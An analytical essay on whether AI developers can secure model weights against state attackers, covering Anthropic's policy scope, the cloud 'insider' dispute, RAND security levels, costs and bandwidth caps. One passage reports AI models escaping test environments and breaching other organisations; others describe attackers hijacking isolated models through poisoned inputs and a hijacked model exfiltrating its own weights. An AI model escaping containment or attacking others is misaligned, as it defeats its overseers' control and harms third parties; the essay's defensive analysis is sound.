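Four days later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and build on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said publicly that their researchers independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

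Nobody has reported such a theft, and officials' fears are not evidence of what China has done. But the episode undermines the proportionality argument's assumption that a model adds less the more resources an attacker already has. An intelligence service's existing resources increase the value of what it steals. A method for breaking an encryption system is most useful to an organisation that has spent years recording encrypted messages and has the computers to work through them, and few if any terrorist groups have either.

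The thief in this case might not need the weights. An outbound data limit slows the copying of terabytes of weights, but a short mathematical paper would get through in about a second. An employee could also memorise the central idea. Brundage made the same point about training methods, which people can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. He therefore doubted that companies could afford to protect most of them, and thought they should concentrate on the weights.

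A foreign developer could use an unreleased model to do AI research. The Cipher Brief argued in 2025 that models built to automate research or generate training data could help Chinese companies develop their next generation of models. These companies could also distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones without having to maintain fake accounts or evade safeguards. In this way China could benefit from American spending on chips that export controls stop it from buying.

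Part of this prediction has since come true with public models. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure and study new model designs, while Zhipu had used it to grade outputs and write training tasks. Neither company had stolen any weights, but both evidently thought a frontier model was useful for making another one. A stronger internal model would presumably be even more useful. This gain to the state is separate from the damage to the original developer's lead.

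### What a test of harmful uplift measures

Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability to do harm that a person or group gets from a model. Anthropic said in its policy that further testing "should confirm" that uplift was small for states, but its formal tests in 2025 covered only some of the ways a state could benefit.

The tests were best suited to biological weapons. An evaluator can give people a difficult task, let some of them use the model and compare the results. If a model stayed well below Anthropic's threshold for helping a state weapons programme, Anthropic had a reasonable basis for saying that stealing the model would not advance such a programme much. However, Anthropic now describes controlled tests as giving only ambiguous evidence about dangerous biological uses.

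The AI research threshold measured something a rival state would want, but a model reached it only if it could fit two years of progress into one. A model that sped up a foreign developer's research by a fifth would have counted as safe, although it might have saved the developer months. Neither hacking nor breaking encryption had a fixed threshold, and no test of a model will measure the value of its developer's unpublished discoveries.

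Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are also built around novices, so they tend to miss what an expert gains. In two of its September cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins, and the company's automatic filters mostly let them work. Anthropic said this was by design, because the filters exist to keep novices from making known weapons. It concluded that filters can't reliably detect a user's intent in work this advanced, which might lead to a medicine or a poison, and that it can safely offer such abilities only to users it has vetted.

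Defenders of the policy could fairly answer that it was about catastrophes, and that a government reading another government's mail, or catching up in AI, is not one. This makes the 2025 exclusion easier to understand. But the ability to find flaws quickly in a country's most secure systems could also contribute to very serious harm. The tests could support the claim that a state would not get much closer to a biological weapon, though not the broader claim that it would gain little.

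### Is a cloud provider's employee an insider?

The other assumption is that a company can say in advance which kinds of attacker it will stop. A dispute in November 2025 showed how hard this is even when no state is involved.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centres, so copies of the weights sit on machines that Anthropic doesn't control. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum he runs where many AI safety researchers write, Habryka started from the principle that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. But if a senior executive at one of the hosts decided to steal Claude, that host's staff could go to the server, tamper with its hardware and read the weights out of its memory.

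Habryka thought none of Anthropic's exclusions covered this. The hosts are not states, and they wouldn't need zero-days to get into their own machines. He also didn't think their staff were "insiders", which he took to mean people who work for Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, argued that the attack was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, and he thought "insiders" could include people at partner companies. He cited a CISA definition that seemed to him to support this reading. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while models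 were at that level.

Habryka answered that he had asked between five and fifteen people and none of them read "insider" that way. Claude and Google's Gemini did not either, though a chatbot's reading of a contested word is weak evidence. His stronger argument was that Karnofsky's reading would, by his estimate, exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

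Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. By "sophisticated insider" he had meant somebody authorised to access the weights, and he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had that authorisation. But the policy's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader, and he wrote that he was not sure why, even after asking around. On his narrower reading, a data-centre worker who has physical access to the machine but no permission to use the weights is still among the attackers the policy covers. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people. Habryka doubted it, because the security specialists he had spoken to did not think an ordinary cloud data centre could keep data in memory safe from the executives who run it. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the systems.

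Habryka thought the theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year at about 6%. When one critic replied that it would be a felony and could send executives to prison, Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for less gain. He also thought it would be reasonable to leave large American competitors out of scope, but complained that Anthropic had promised something else.

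The dispute is relevant to state attackers because the same act by the same person can fit several of the policy's categories. A technician at a cloud provider who copies the weights might be part of a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, or a sophisticated insider, which is not. If the technician is secretly working for a foreign government, the theft is out of scope for a different reason.

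A developer's own employees raise the same problem. In 2024, as The Cipher Brief noted, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Suppose two Anthropic employees without access to the weights each try to break into the systems that hold them. One wants to sell the weights to a competitor, and the other reports to an intelligence service. Version 2.2 promised to defend against only the first, but the company's controls respond to what employees do, and these two do the same thing. Anthropic might learn months later which one worked for a state, or never find out. This also makes it hard to hold Anthropic to its promise, because a state connection discovered after a theft would put that theft out of scope.

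### AI is narrowing the gap between attackers

Companies have traditionally inferred who was attacking them partly from the skill of the attack. A long campaign with custom-made tools suggested a government, because few others could afford the specialists. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this inference was no longer reliable, because AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals.

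In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out much of an attack on their own. Less than a year later, it found every class of attacker it investigated using AI agents this way, and anyone can now download software that provides much of the setup. People it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, had AI agents do nearly all the work of one theft. In about 34 hours they collected more than 2,100 sets of credentials for the accounts of over 40 organisations. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

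These cases are limited evidence, because Anthropic chose them for being unusual and none of the attackers was trying to copy a frontier developer's weights. AI can also write tools, search for flaws and sort stolen data, which once took a large team, but it does not give a criminal gang a decade to place an agent inside a company, influence over a chip supplier or the legal protection of a government. A top-priority state operation (OC5) therefore remains very different from crime, while the digital side of a routine state operation (OC4) looks much less distinctive than it did.

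This is a problem for Anthropic's list of excluded attackers, which includes about ten non-state groups. If a good model can find the flaws, and several models are nearly as good as Mythos, many more non-state groups may soon be able to build novel attack chains. Anthropic would then have to either exclude more and more of the criminals it has promised to stop, or accept that keeping its promise now requires defences it once thought necessary only against states.

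AI models carried out some recent break-ins without a human attacker. DW reported that two OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic then checked its records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got out of a test and breached another organisation. A list of human attackers, such as criminals, spies and employees, has no obvious place for these models.

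### Drawing the line by technique

A developer could instead promise to stop particular actions, whether the attacker is a technician, a competitor's spy or a foreign agent. It might promise that no single person can copy the weights, or that an attacker who controls most of its network still can't move more than a set amount of data out each day. A hired team could test both promises by attempting what they rule out, and nobody would need to know who an attacker was working for.

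Anthropic's wording already does some of this by excluding novel attack chains. But "novel" is a poor criterion, because it depends on how rare a technique is at the time. The Russian group's agents produced altered malware whenever a security product detected the previous version. If every competent criminal can do the same, an exclusion for novel attacks covers a growing share of ordinary crime.

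A line based on physical facts should last longer, because better attack software doesn't change how many people must approve a transfer, how large a file is or whether a machine has an outside connection. An attacker can still look for a route that the promise doesn't mention, and RAND lists 38 routes to cover. A limit designed around very large files also doesn't protect a short proof or a training method.

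A developer also can't determine how strong its barriers should be from a list of techniques. It still has to consider who would want the model, including governments, and what they would do with it. The type of attacker is useful for estimating the danger, but a developer would do better to base its promise on what an attacker must be unable to do.

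## Is it impossible for a company to stop a top intelligence service?

A promise that an attacker will be unable to do something is hardest to keep against a top intelligence service. The main support for the view that no company could keep such a promise is RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

That judgment is limited to defenses built from off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. RAND explained that these could not protect an internet-connected system against a capable, determined state, so several of the SL5 measures would first have to be developed. It had also left out any measure that needed novel research or might prove unworkable, so what was missing in 2024 was mostly products and buildings. The largest gap was in serving a model to customers while keeping its weights safe.

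### From "currently not possible" to "no plausible path"

Anthropic quoted this judgment when it replaced its policy in February 2026. It says it already thought in 2023 that some later safeguards, such as keeping state-level attackers from misusing its models, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, went further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post he published the same day as the new version, speaking only for himself. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities for which the old policy required protection from state-backed programmes. He did not believe there was "a plausible path" to such protection in that time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar,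 for example by releasing models only in very limited settings.

Karnofsky thinks the necessary security measures are incompatible, in the near term, with being a "high-velocity AI development company", which leaves open what a slower company could do. The old policy was about state-level attackers in general, but when he considers whether Anthropic could quickly reach the necessary security, he imagines the best-resourced states making its weights a top target, and quotes RAND on SL5. We can infer little from that evidence about routine state operations (OC4).

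### What SL4 and SL5 require

The last column of this table is a rough estimate based on RAND's comments and the draft SL5 standard that the SL5 Task Force wrote in March 2026.

| Part of the defence | What SL4 requires | What SL5 adds | How soon a company could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Isolated storage for the weights | No outside connection for any weights except those in live use | Equipment is on sale, but the company has to reorganise its work around it |
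| Ways out | Hardware that caps outgoing data; specialised devices on every outside interface | Very few outside connections; answers that always take the same time to compute | A cap is possible now; safe devices for serving customers need development |
| Hardware | Encrypted processing where available; audited code in every device | Mathematical verification of key components; only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers | Partly on sale; better chips take years |
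| Staff | Advanced insider-threat programme; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Supervision of everyone who enters; protection for executives and key staff | Can start now, though private vetting has limits |
| Sites | More guards; no unauthorised devices near the machines; protection against eavesdropping | Routine inspection of devices; defences against subtler leaked signals | Builders know the methods, but construction takes years |
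| Testing | Staff who can find zero-days; testers with experience of intelligence agencies | A constant search for unknown flaws in the company's own systems | Depends on hiring the right specialists |

**Networks.** The draft standard is meant to isolate a company's most sensitive work without ending ordinary research. Thiergart and colleagues put all of that work on a network with no outside connection, which can extend over several buildings. Inside it they place "weight enclaves", which contain only the machines that work directly with the weights. An enclave runs only tested and digitally signed code, and nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers and AI models can still try out new code quickly in the rest of the network. Sella Nevo similarly told AI Frontiers that most work at a developer doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules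 would apply only to small groups.

Training is the awkward part because each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. Developers that spread a training run over several data centres may find this unworkable. The draft offers one speculative workaround, in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day.

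A limit on outgoing data is the last defense if everything else fails. To make the theft of a two-terabyte model take two years, a company would have to cap outgoing data at about 32 kilobytes a second, or some 5,000 words of plain text. That is plenty for people reading a model's answers, tight for thousands of AI agents, and far too little for a popular public product. A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can compress the weights first, so a careful company would set the cap lower. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only summaries.

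RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm that work greatly. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right, depending on whether the model serves a research team or the public.

A model's weights are also harder to protect when the model is offered to the public. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers couldn't extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Nevo contrasted this with encryption, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. RAND wanted comparable protection for AI, modelled on hardware security modules,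 which are sealed devices that use a secret without revealing it.

**Hardware.** At SL4 a company should use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the chip that is working on it. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial products are designed on the assumption that nobody will physically attack the chip. A hacker who controls the host might also run permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. One research design from 2024 addresses this by having the chip check the order of operations. But a chipmaker has to build such features into the silicon before it finalises the design, so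 a developer can't get them added to chips already on sale.

**Staff.** The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and people at the top two levels also sit for interviews. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private imitation of government vetting but doubt that it is enough. Laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. AI Frontiers noted that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, which could make thorough background checks impossible for many of the people a developer most wants to hire.

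A company can make up for some of this by giving fewer people access, but RAND's specialists disagreed about that too. Some insisted on limiting access to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is stricter still. It recommends that once AI can automate research, the industry aim to ensure that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, gain little ability to cause a catastrophe.

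The methods for securing sites are decades old, because governments already use them to build rooms for their most secret material. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the American rules for these rooms, which require unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking double doors, shielding against escaping radio signals and no wireless devices. A company can't easily add all this to an existing data centre.

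### How much is still unsolved?

Jeffrey Ladish gave an optimistic estimate in a conference talk in February 2024. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and had earlier worked on Anthropic's security team. He thought developers were not on track to secure their weights but could do so without new fundamental science, and he called securing them one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. Engineers already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware. Recent phones, for example, are much harder to break into because they contain separate security chips. In his view, developers still had to apply this knowledge to a very complicated set of systems and do some new research and development.

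Ladish also reported RAND's suggestion that this work might take up to five years. He didn't know whether the figure was right and invited his audience to prove it wrong. Five years from his talk is early 2029, close to the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. In his 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo agreed that the United States was still years away. He wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposed small pilot sites that run finished models, followed by full-scale secure data centres, which he thought unlikely to appear without government support.

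The draft standard is meant to keep that date achievable. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it. This requires starting the slow steps years earlier: choosing and designing sites, agreeing security features with chipmakers, setting up a vetting system and finding trustworthy suppliers. The draft's acknowledged contributors include Anthropic's deputy head of information security and OpenAI's chief information security officer, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The Task Force is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme that lists one of the team's members.

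The draft contradicts Ladish on one point. An isolated network still needs data from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions in that data that hijack the AI models inside or corrupt their training. Thiergart and colleagues want every incoming file held in a separate area until it passes a check, but they admit that no existing check works well against a sophisticated attacker and that solving the problem will take breakthroughs. The problem matters more than it did in 2024 because AI models now do much of the work inside these companies. The risk is mainly sabotage, however, since a hijacked model that tried to send out its own weights would still be limited by the cap on outgoing data.

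Karnofsky's two years, counted from February 2026, end just when the Task Force hopes SL5 will become available, so the two are not far apart on the facts. They disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. Karnofsky concluded that a company shouldn't commit to a target it will probably miss, while the Task Force concluded that it should order the chips and design the buildings now.

### What Anthropic has built so far

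Anthropic's "moonshot" research projects are the closest thing to a public test by a developer. *Previous goals*, an archive of the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, shows that the company started with seven candidates in February 2026, including a vetting programme for high-risk roles and a study of using confidential computing throughout its research. It chose two in April.

The first was a mock secure research environment, a small-scale trial of how the company's main work would run under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. The plan included isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted an inventory of the necessary components, with a first estimate of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the date to 30 September so the people involved could work on more general security improvements. It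 added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

By October Anthropic had reported more progress. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure lost productivity, and had examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to implement them, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it had largely set aside the physical security part of the project in favour of other work, and it did not include a figure for lost productivity in its update.

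Running a finished model in isolation is also easier than isolating training and research, which need far more people, code and data to move in and out. Anthropic's October plan is therefore compatible with its doubts in May.

The second project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker can't secretly swap or alter the model. It has little to do with theft. Anthropic has a prototype running on its live service, and digitally signs all the text that passes between its models and internal systems. So far the signatures have revealed one rare, harmless fault.

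The general improvements that took priority in May have a target date of 1 July 2027 and now include the physical security of Anthropic's own data centres. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the model a foreign government would most want to steal could exist several months before the company finishes a programme that falls well short of SL5.

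### From "SL5 is impossible" to "states are out of scope"

SL4 may be achievable even if SL5 is not, and SL4 is roughly what version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also called its recommendations the "north star" for its own planning. The impossibility of SL5 would therefore explain little about why the company couldn't promise the level it recommends.

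SL4 would still be hard to achieve. RAND warned that a company would have to give up far more productivity and convenience than for SL3, and that moving critical protections into hardware may require changes to data centres. But the obstacles are expense and delay, and a company can reduce both by starting early.

SL4 is worth reaching even if it will not be enough, because every SL5 measure builds on it and because less capable states, or busy ones, will keep mounting routine operations. A defender of the exclusion could reply that SL4 is the wrong target, since Ladish thought it realistic to expect the leading states to put the leading AI companies high on their lists of targets, in which case only SL5 would do. This is a serious reason to think that companies will need more than SL4. RAND generally advised companies to finish one level before starting the next, but added that a company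 in a hurry should begin the slowest measures of the higher levels at the same time.

In its first risk report, Anthropic doesn't fully extend the argument about SL5 to all states, and attributes its security shortfall to a lack of investment so far. Extending the argument is more tempting in public debate, where "a top service can get into anything" easily becomes a reason not to discuss any state.

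Calling defense impossible also overlooks that security is a matter of degree. Ladish believes that an advanced state can break into almost any target, but that the cost forces it to choose among them, since replacing an exposed zero-day can cost millions of dollars. A developer that makes itself more expensive to attack will be breached by fewer attackers, even if the best can still get in.

Slowing a theft also helps. An incomplete set of weights is generally of little use, and if a thief needs a year to copy the whole set, the owner may have already replaced the model by then.

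But this only works if a company closes all the easy routes. RAND stressed that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, an excellent limit on outgoing data at one data centre is useless if a forgotten copy of the weights sits somewhere else. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic made this sort of mistake. He still thinks its limits on outgoing data were a good bet, but suspects that its focus on them and on the weights led it to neglect many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against all kinds of attacker.

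### Can anyone protect a file in daily use?

Some sceptics think that even a full set of SL5 measures would fail. A company has to decrypt its weights somewhere to use them, and it would have to stop every attack for years, while each repair, software update and new employee gives the attacker another chance.

If a top intelligence service has a 3% chance of stealing the weights each month, independent of other months, the company has an 83% chance of keeping them safe for six months but only a 48% chance for two years. To have an 80% chance over two years, it would need to hold the monthly risk below 1%. Nobody can measure risks that small for a type of attack with no publicly known cases, so a company that met this standard would have trouble proving it.

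The same numbers also show why the length of time matters. Two years is a long time for a model to stay at the frontier, and a defence that is hopeless over that period may be fairly good over the months when the model is most valuable. This helps only to a limited extent, because the intelligence service will also want the next model and may still have access to the company's systems from the first operation.

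Past cases mostly support the sceptics. The US government had every reason to protect the plans for the American F-35 fighter, but Ladish described how China stole many of them by starting with the less secure of the many companies that worked on it. Chinese state hackers also took about 22 million records from the US government's personnel office.

Neither case closely resembles that of model weights. Aircraft plans have to circulate among hundreds of engineers at different firms, whereas a developer can keep its weights on a few machines and limit how fast they can be copied out. A developer's research ideas are much more like the plans, so the sceptics' argument is stronger for a company's secrets in general than for its weights.

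They argue more convincingly that, because the measures are so inconvenient, a developer may adopt a milder version and call it equivalent. The draft standard makes this possible by letting a company's own security chief certify that its buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Outside testers can help, but Ladish pointed out that they can't legally do some of what a foreign service would, such as planting spies among the staff.

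If the sceptics are right that a company can't stop a top intelligence service, it can't fairly be blamed for failing to do so. But it still chooses whether to train a model, and if it knows that a foreign government will be able to steal the model, the likely theft is one of the risks of training it. The surest protection is then not to train the model, or to wait until the defences exist. Karnofsky accepts that a pause might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to pause too, but he doesn't think it can. His argument then depends on what Anthropic's competitors would do rather than on what an intelligence service can do.

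## What would state-level security cost in money and research speed?

To keep out state attackers, a developer would have to pay for secure buildings, special hardware and more staff, and its researchers would work more slowly. Brundage thinks the slower research is the bigger problem. In his experience, people at AI companies resist new security measures more because the measures interfere with their work than because of the expense. Little evidence has been published on either the expense or the slowdown, but there is enough to see where most of the burden would fall.

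### What the money would buy

Few people have published estimates for SL5, and even fewer have for SL4. The two clearest, both for SL5, come from Ladish's 2024 talk and Nevo's essay for IFP, an American think tank.

| Who | When | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | About a third of the total budget of an AI company or AI division | Everything needed to reach SL5 |
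| Nevo | 2025 | "Tens of billions" of dollars | Full-scale SL5 data centres that the government would own and run with private partners |

Neither figure comes with a breakdown, and Ladish called his a guess. His figure is a share of the budget, so a developer that spends $30 billion a year would have to spend $10 billion of it on security. But much of the work, such as designing a secure network, doesn't get more expensive just because the company has grown.

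Nevo's figure is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of chips, power and buildings. A full-scale AI data centre costs billions of dollars even with ordinary security, so the extra cost of state-level security could be a modest part of the total.

Either sum is small compared with what the industry spends on computing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will pass a trillion dollars by 2027. If Nevo's sites cost $30 billion, that would be 3% of a trillion. But most of this money doesn't belong to the developers. The cloud companies that host Claude, for example, would have to make the changes and would presumably pass the cost on to Anthropic.

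The cost also depends on when a company starts. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, building in security features from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way to get them. Each large data centre that opens without them therefore adds to the eventual cost.

Delay may cost more than construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, though its financial model covered data centres in general and did not look at security in particular. If shielded walls and interlocking doors delayed opening by three months, a proportional loss would be about $125 million, or $1.25 billion for a site ten times the size. A developer can avoid much of this by planning the security and the building together.

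RAND's attacker budgets are a poor guide to the cost of SL4, because a defender has to guard every route while an attacker needs only one. RAND's comparison of the levels supports only the conclusion that SL4 would cost a good deal more than SL3 and much less than SL5.

### Does the spending match the warnings?

In a Financial Times report of 4 December, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said AI developers spend too little on cybersecurity given what they say about risk (summarised in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). She thought they could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (quoted in Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

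Neuberger used to lead intelligence operations at the NSA, so she knows what a capable attacker can do. But neither account of her criticism includes a spending figure, and outsiders can't check the ratio without the companies' security budgets. Faisal notes that Anthropic says it is investing heavily. Both could be right, because a security budget can be very large for a software company and still look small for a company that warns its products could cause a catastrophe.

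Developers can find large sums for security in general. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to strengthening the cyberdefences of organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The pledge covers AI tools, training and technical help, so some of it may not be cash, and none of it is for OpenAI's own defences. Still, the amount matches the budget RAND assumes for an attack of the highest class.

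Better security would take more than a larger budget. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the Financial Times that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access. Mehta says these measures could slow the development of new models.

### A researcher's working day

How much a security measure slows research depends mostly on how often researchers run into it. Losing direct access to the weights would disrupt most staff the least, because, as Brundage and Nevo both note, most staff work doesn't require it. Staff send the model a prompt and read the answer, which they could still do through a restricted interface.

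People who train models, adjust them or study their inner workings need the weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require them to work inside the weight enclaves, using only tested and signed code. Researchers often run a few lines of code, look at the result and try something slightly different. If a researcher completes ten such rounds in an eight-hour day, at 48 minutes each, adding an hour of testing and signing to every round would reduce the number to four or five.

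Researchers would adapt, for example by testing several changes at once or by first trying an idea on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, which the draft allows. But some faults appear only in the full model, and researchers would still have to use the slow process to work on those.

Approval by a second person takes little time, but finding the right person causes delays. Under the draft, at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Only that group may enter the secure rooms unescorted, so a member has to accompany everyone else, including employees one level below. If a training run fails at three in the morning, thousands of chips may sit idle until someone with the right clearance is available. Carnegie's estimate works out at nearly $60,000 for each hour that a 100-megawatt site opens late, which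 gives a rough idea of what an idle hour costs.

A company can avoid most of this slowdown by hiring more staff. Thirty more vetted employees to cover nights and weekends, at $500,000 each, would cost $15 million a year. Anthropic already requires a second person to approve access to its weights and has kept releasing models. Some of the apparent loss in research speed is therefore a staffing expense, so Neuberger's criticism has some merit here.

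The research speed a company loses by keeping its teams apart is much harder to recover by spending money. Brundage argues that dividing up information about models and algorithms leaves fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem. The person who spots a fault often works on something else, or remembers that another team tried the same idea a year ago and gave up. If the company keeps that person from hearing about the problem, two teams can spend months on the same dead end.

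A research group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues. If the company splits it into five teams of 20 that can't discuss their work with each other, only 950 of those pairs can still talk about their work, a loss of about four-fifths. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but managers can't tell in advance which ones.

Thiergart, who wants developers to reach SL5, said in 2025 that the extreme separation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Brundage makes a similar point by comparing AI research with maintaining a decades-old nuclear weapon. The weapon's design is settled, so the people maintaining it don't need to know much about each other's work. AI researchers do need to talk to each other and see what others are doing, so he thinks the most extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed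 to protect.

However, a company needs far less separation between its staff to protect its weights than to protect its ideas. Two researchers can discuss a training method over lunch without either being able to copy a terabyte of weights. Thiergart and colleagues likewise vary the building requirements according to whether a company mainly fears theft of weights or also fears sabotage and theft of research secrets. The claim that state-level security would cripple research is therefore much stronger if the security must cover everything a developer knows than if it must cover only the weights.

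An isolated network would affect the most people. The draft allows access to the protected network only from secure rooms, which rules out working from home. Staff in those rooms may not use wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Neither they nor their AI agents can look things up on the internet from a machine on that network. If a researcher reads about a new method and wants to try it, its code has to wait in the holding area for incoming files, and a person may have to review anything the automatic checks flag.

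Thiergart had warned that few of the best engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft would let them work in secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centres. But Brundage notes that employees already complain about fairly standard requests, such as using a company phone, so working in a room without any phones would be a lot to ask.

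Software updates would also slow down. A developer's systems depend on code from many sources, and Brundage says everything is "constantly changing and breaking". Under the draft, each change inside an enclave needs testing and a signature. RAND's 2026 design for secure sites that only run finished models goes further and keeps the software fixed. That suits a model that answers questions for a government agency but would be awkward for a research group that changes its training code every day. Slow updates also weaken security by delaying repairs for newly discovered flaws, though isolation partly offsets this by giving outsiders fewer ways to exploit them.

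Nobody has published a measurement of the total of these delays. Brundage says a measure that slowed a company's research or product development by a hypothetical 50% would be "simply untenable", but he thinks most single measures would cause much smaller slowdowns. He expects the trouble to come from introducing them all at once, which is why companies tighten their security gradually.

Karnofsky claims that the necessary measures are incompatible with being a "high-velocity AI development company." This is plausible for full SL5, because research staff would run into several of these obstacles every day. It is less convincing for a company that aims for SL4 and focuses on protecting its model weights, because most of its researchers could work much as they did before.

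Thiergart and colleagues also expect the effects on revenue and research speed to change as AI automates research. A developer would then gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would give up less by cutting that model off from customers. But it would still need revenue from customers to pay for its chips. If thousands of AI agents were running experiments, requiring two people to approve each sensitive step could become a serious bottleneck.

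### Copying a terabyte at 10 megabits per second

A company can calculate both what it gains and what it gives up by limiting outbound data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 10 million bits per second would take a little over nine days, compared with about 13 minutes at 10 billion bits per second.

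The next table gives the same calculation for other limits. The last column shows how many conversations the model could hold at once if it wrote 200 characters of plain text per second in each and nothing else used the connection.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 600 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About 6,000 |
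| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | About 60,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 600,000 |

At 10 megabits per second, the defender has nine days to notice the theft. In practice it should have longer, because a thief who used the whole connection would block everyone else's traffic and staff would soon notice. If the thief took only a tenth of the capacity, to blend in with normal traffic, the copying would last about three months. A limit set in hardware also still works when hackers have taken over the computers behind it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend watching for hidden messages and unusual traffic as well.

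The bandwidth limit would slow researchers whenever they needed to move a lot of data. Moving 50 gigabytes of a model's recorded internal activity out of the enclave for analysis would take about 11 hours, even if nothing else were using the connection. Researchers could instead analyse the data inside the enclave, under the stricter rules about code. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to carry it out. This would save bandwidth, but the company would then do much of its practical work with weaker models.

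A connection of 10 megabits per second could carry six thousand simultaneous conversations. That might be enough for a company's own staff or a few government agencies, but it is far too little for a popular public product, and images and video would use up the connection much faster than text. The company could serve more customers by running the model at more sites, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled ten of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the whole model in less than a day. Security therefore depends on the total flow out of all the sites that hold a copy.

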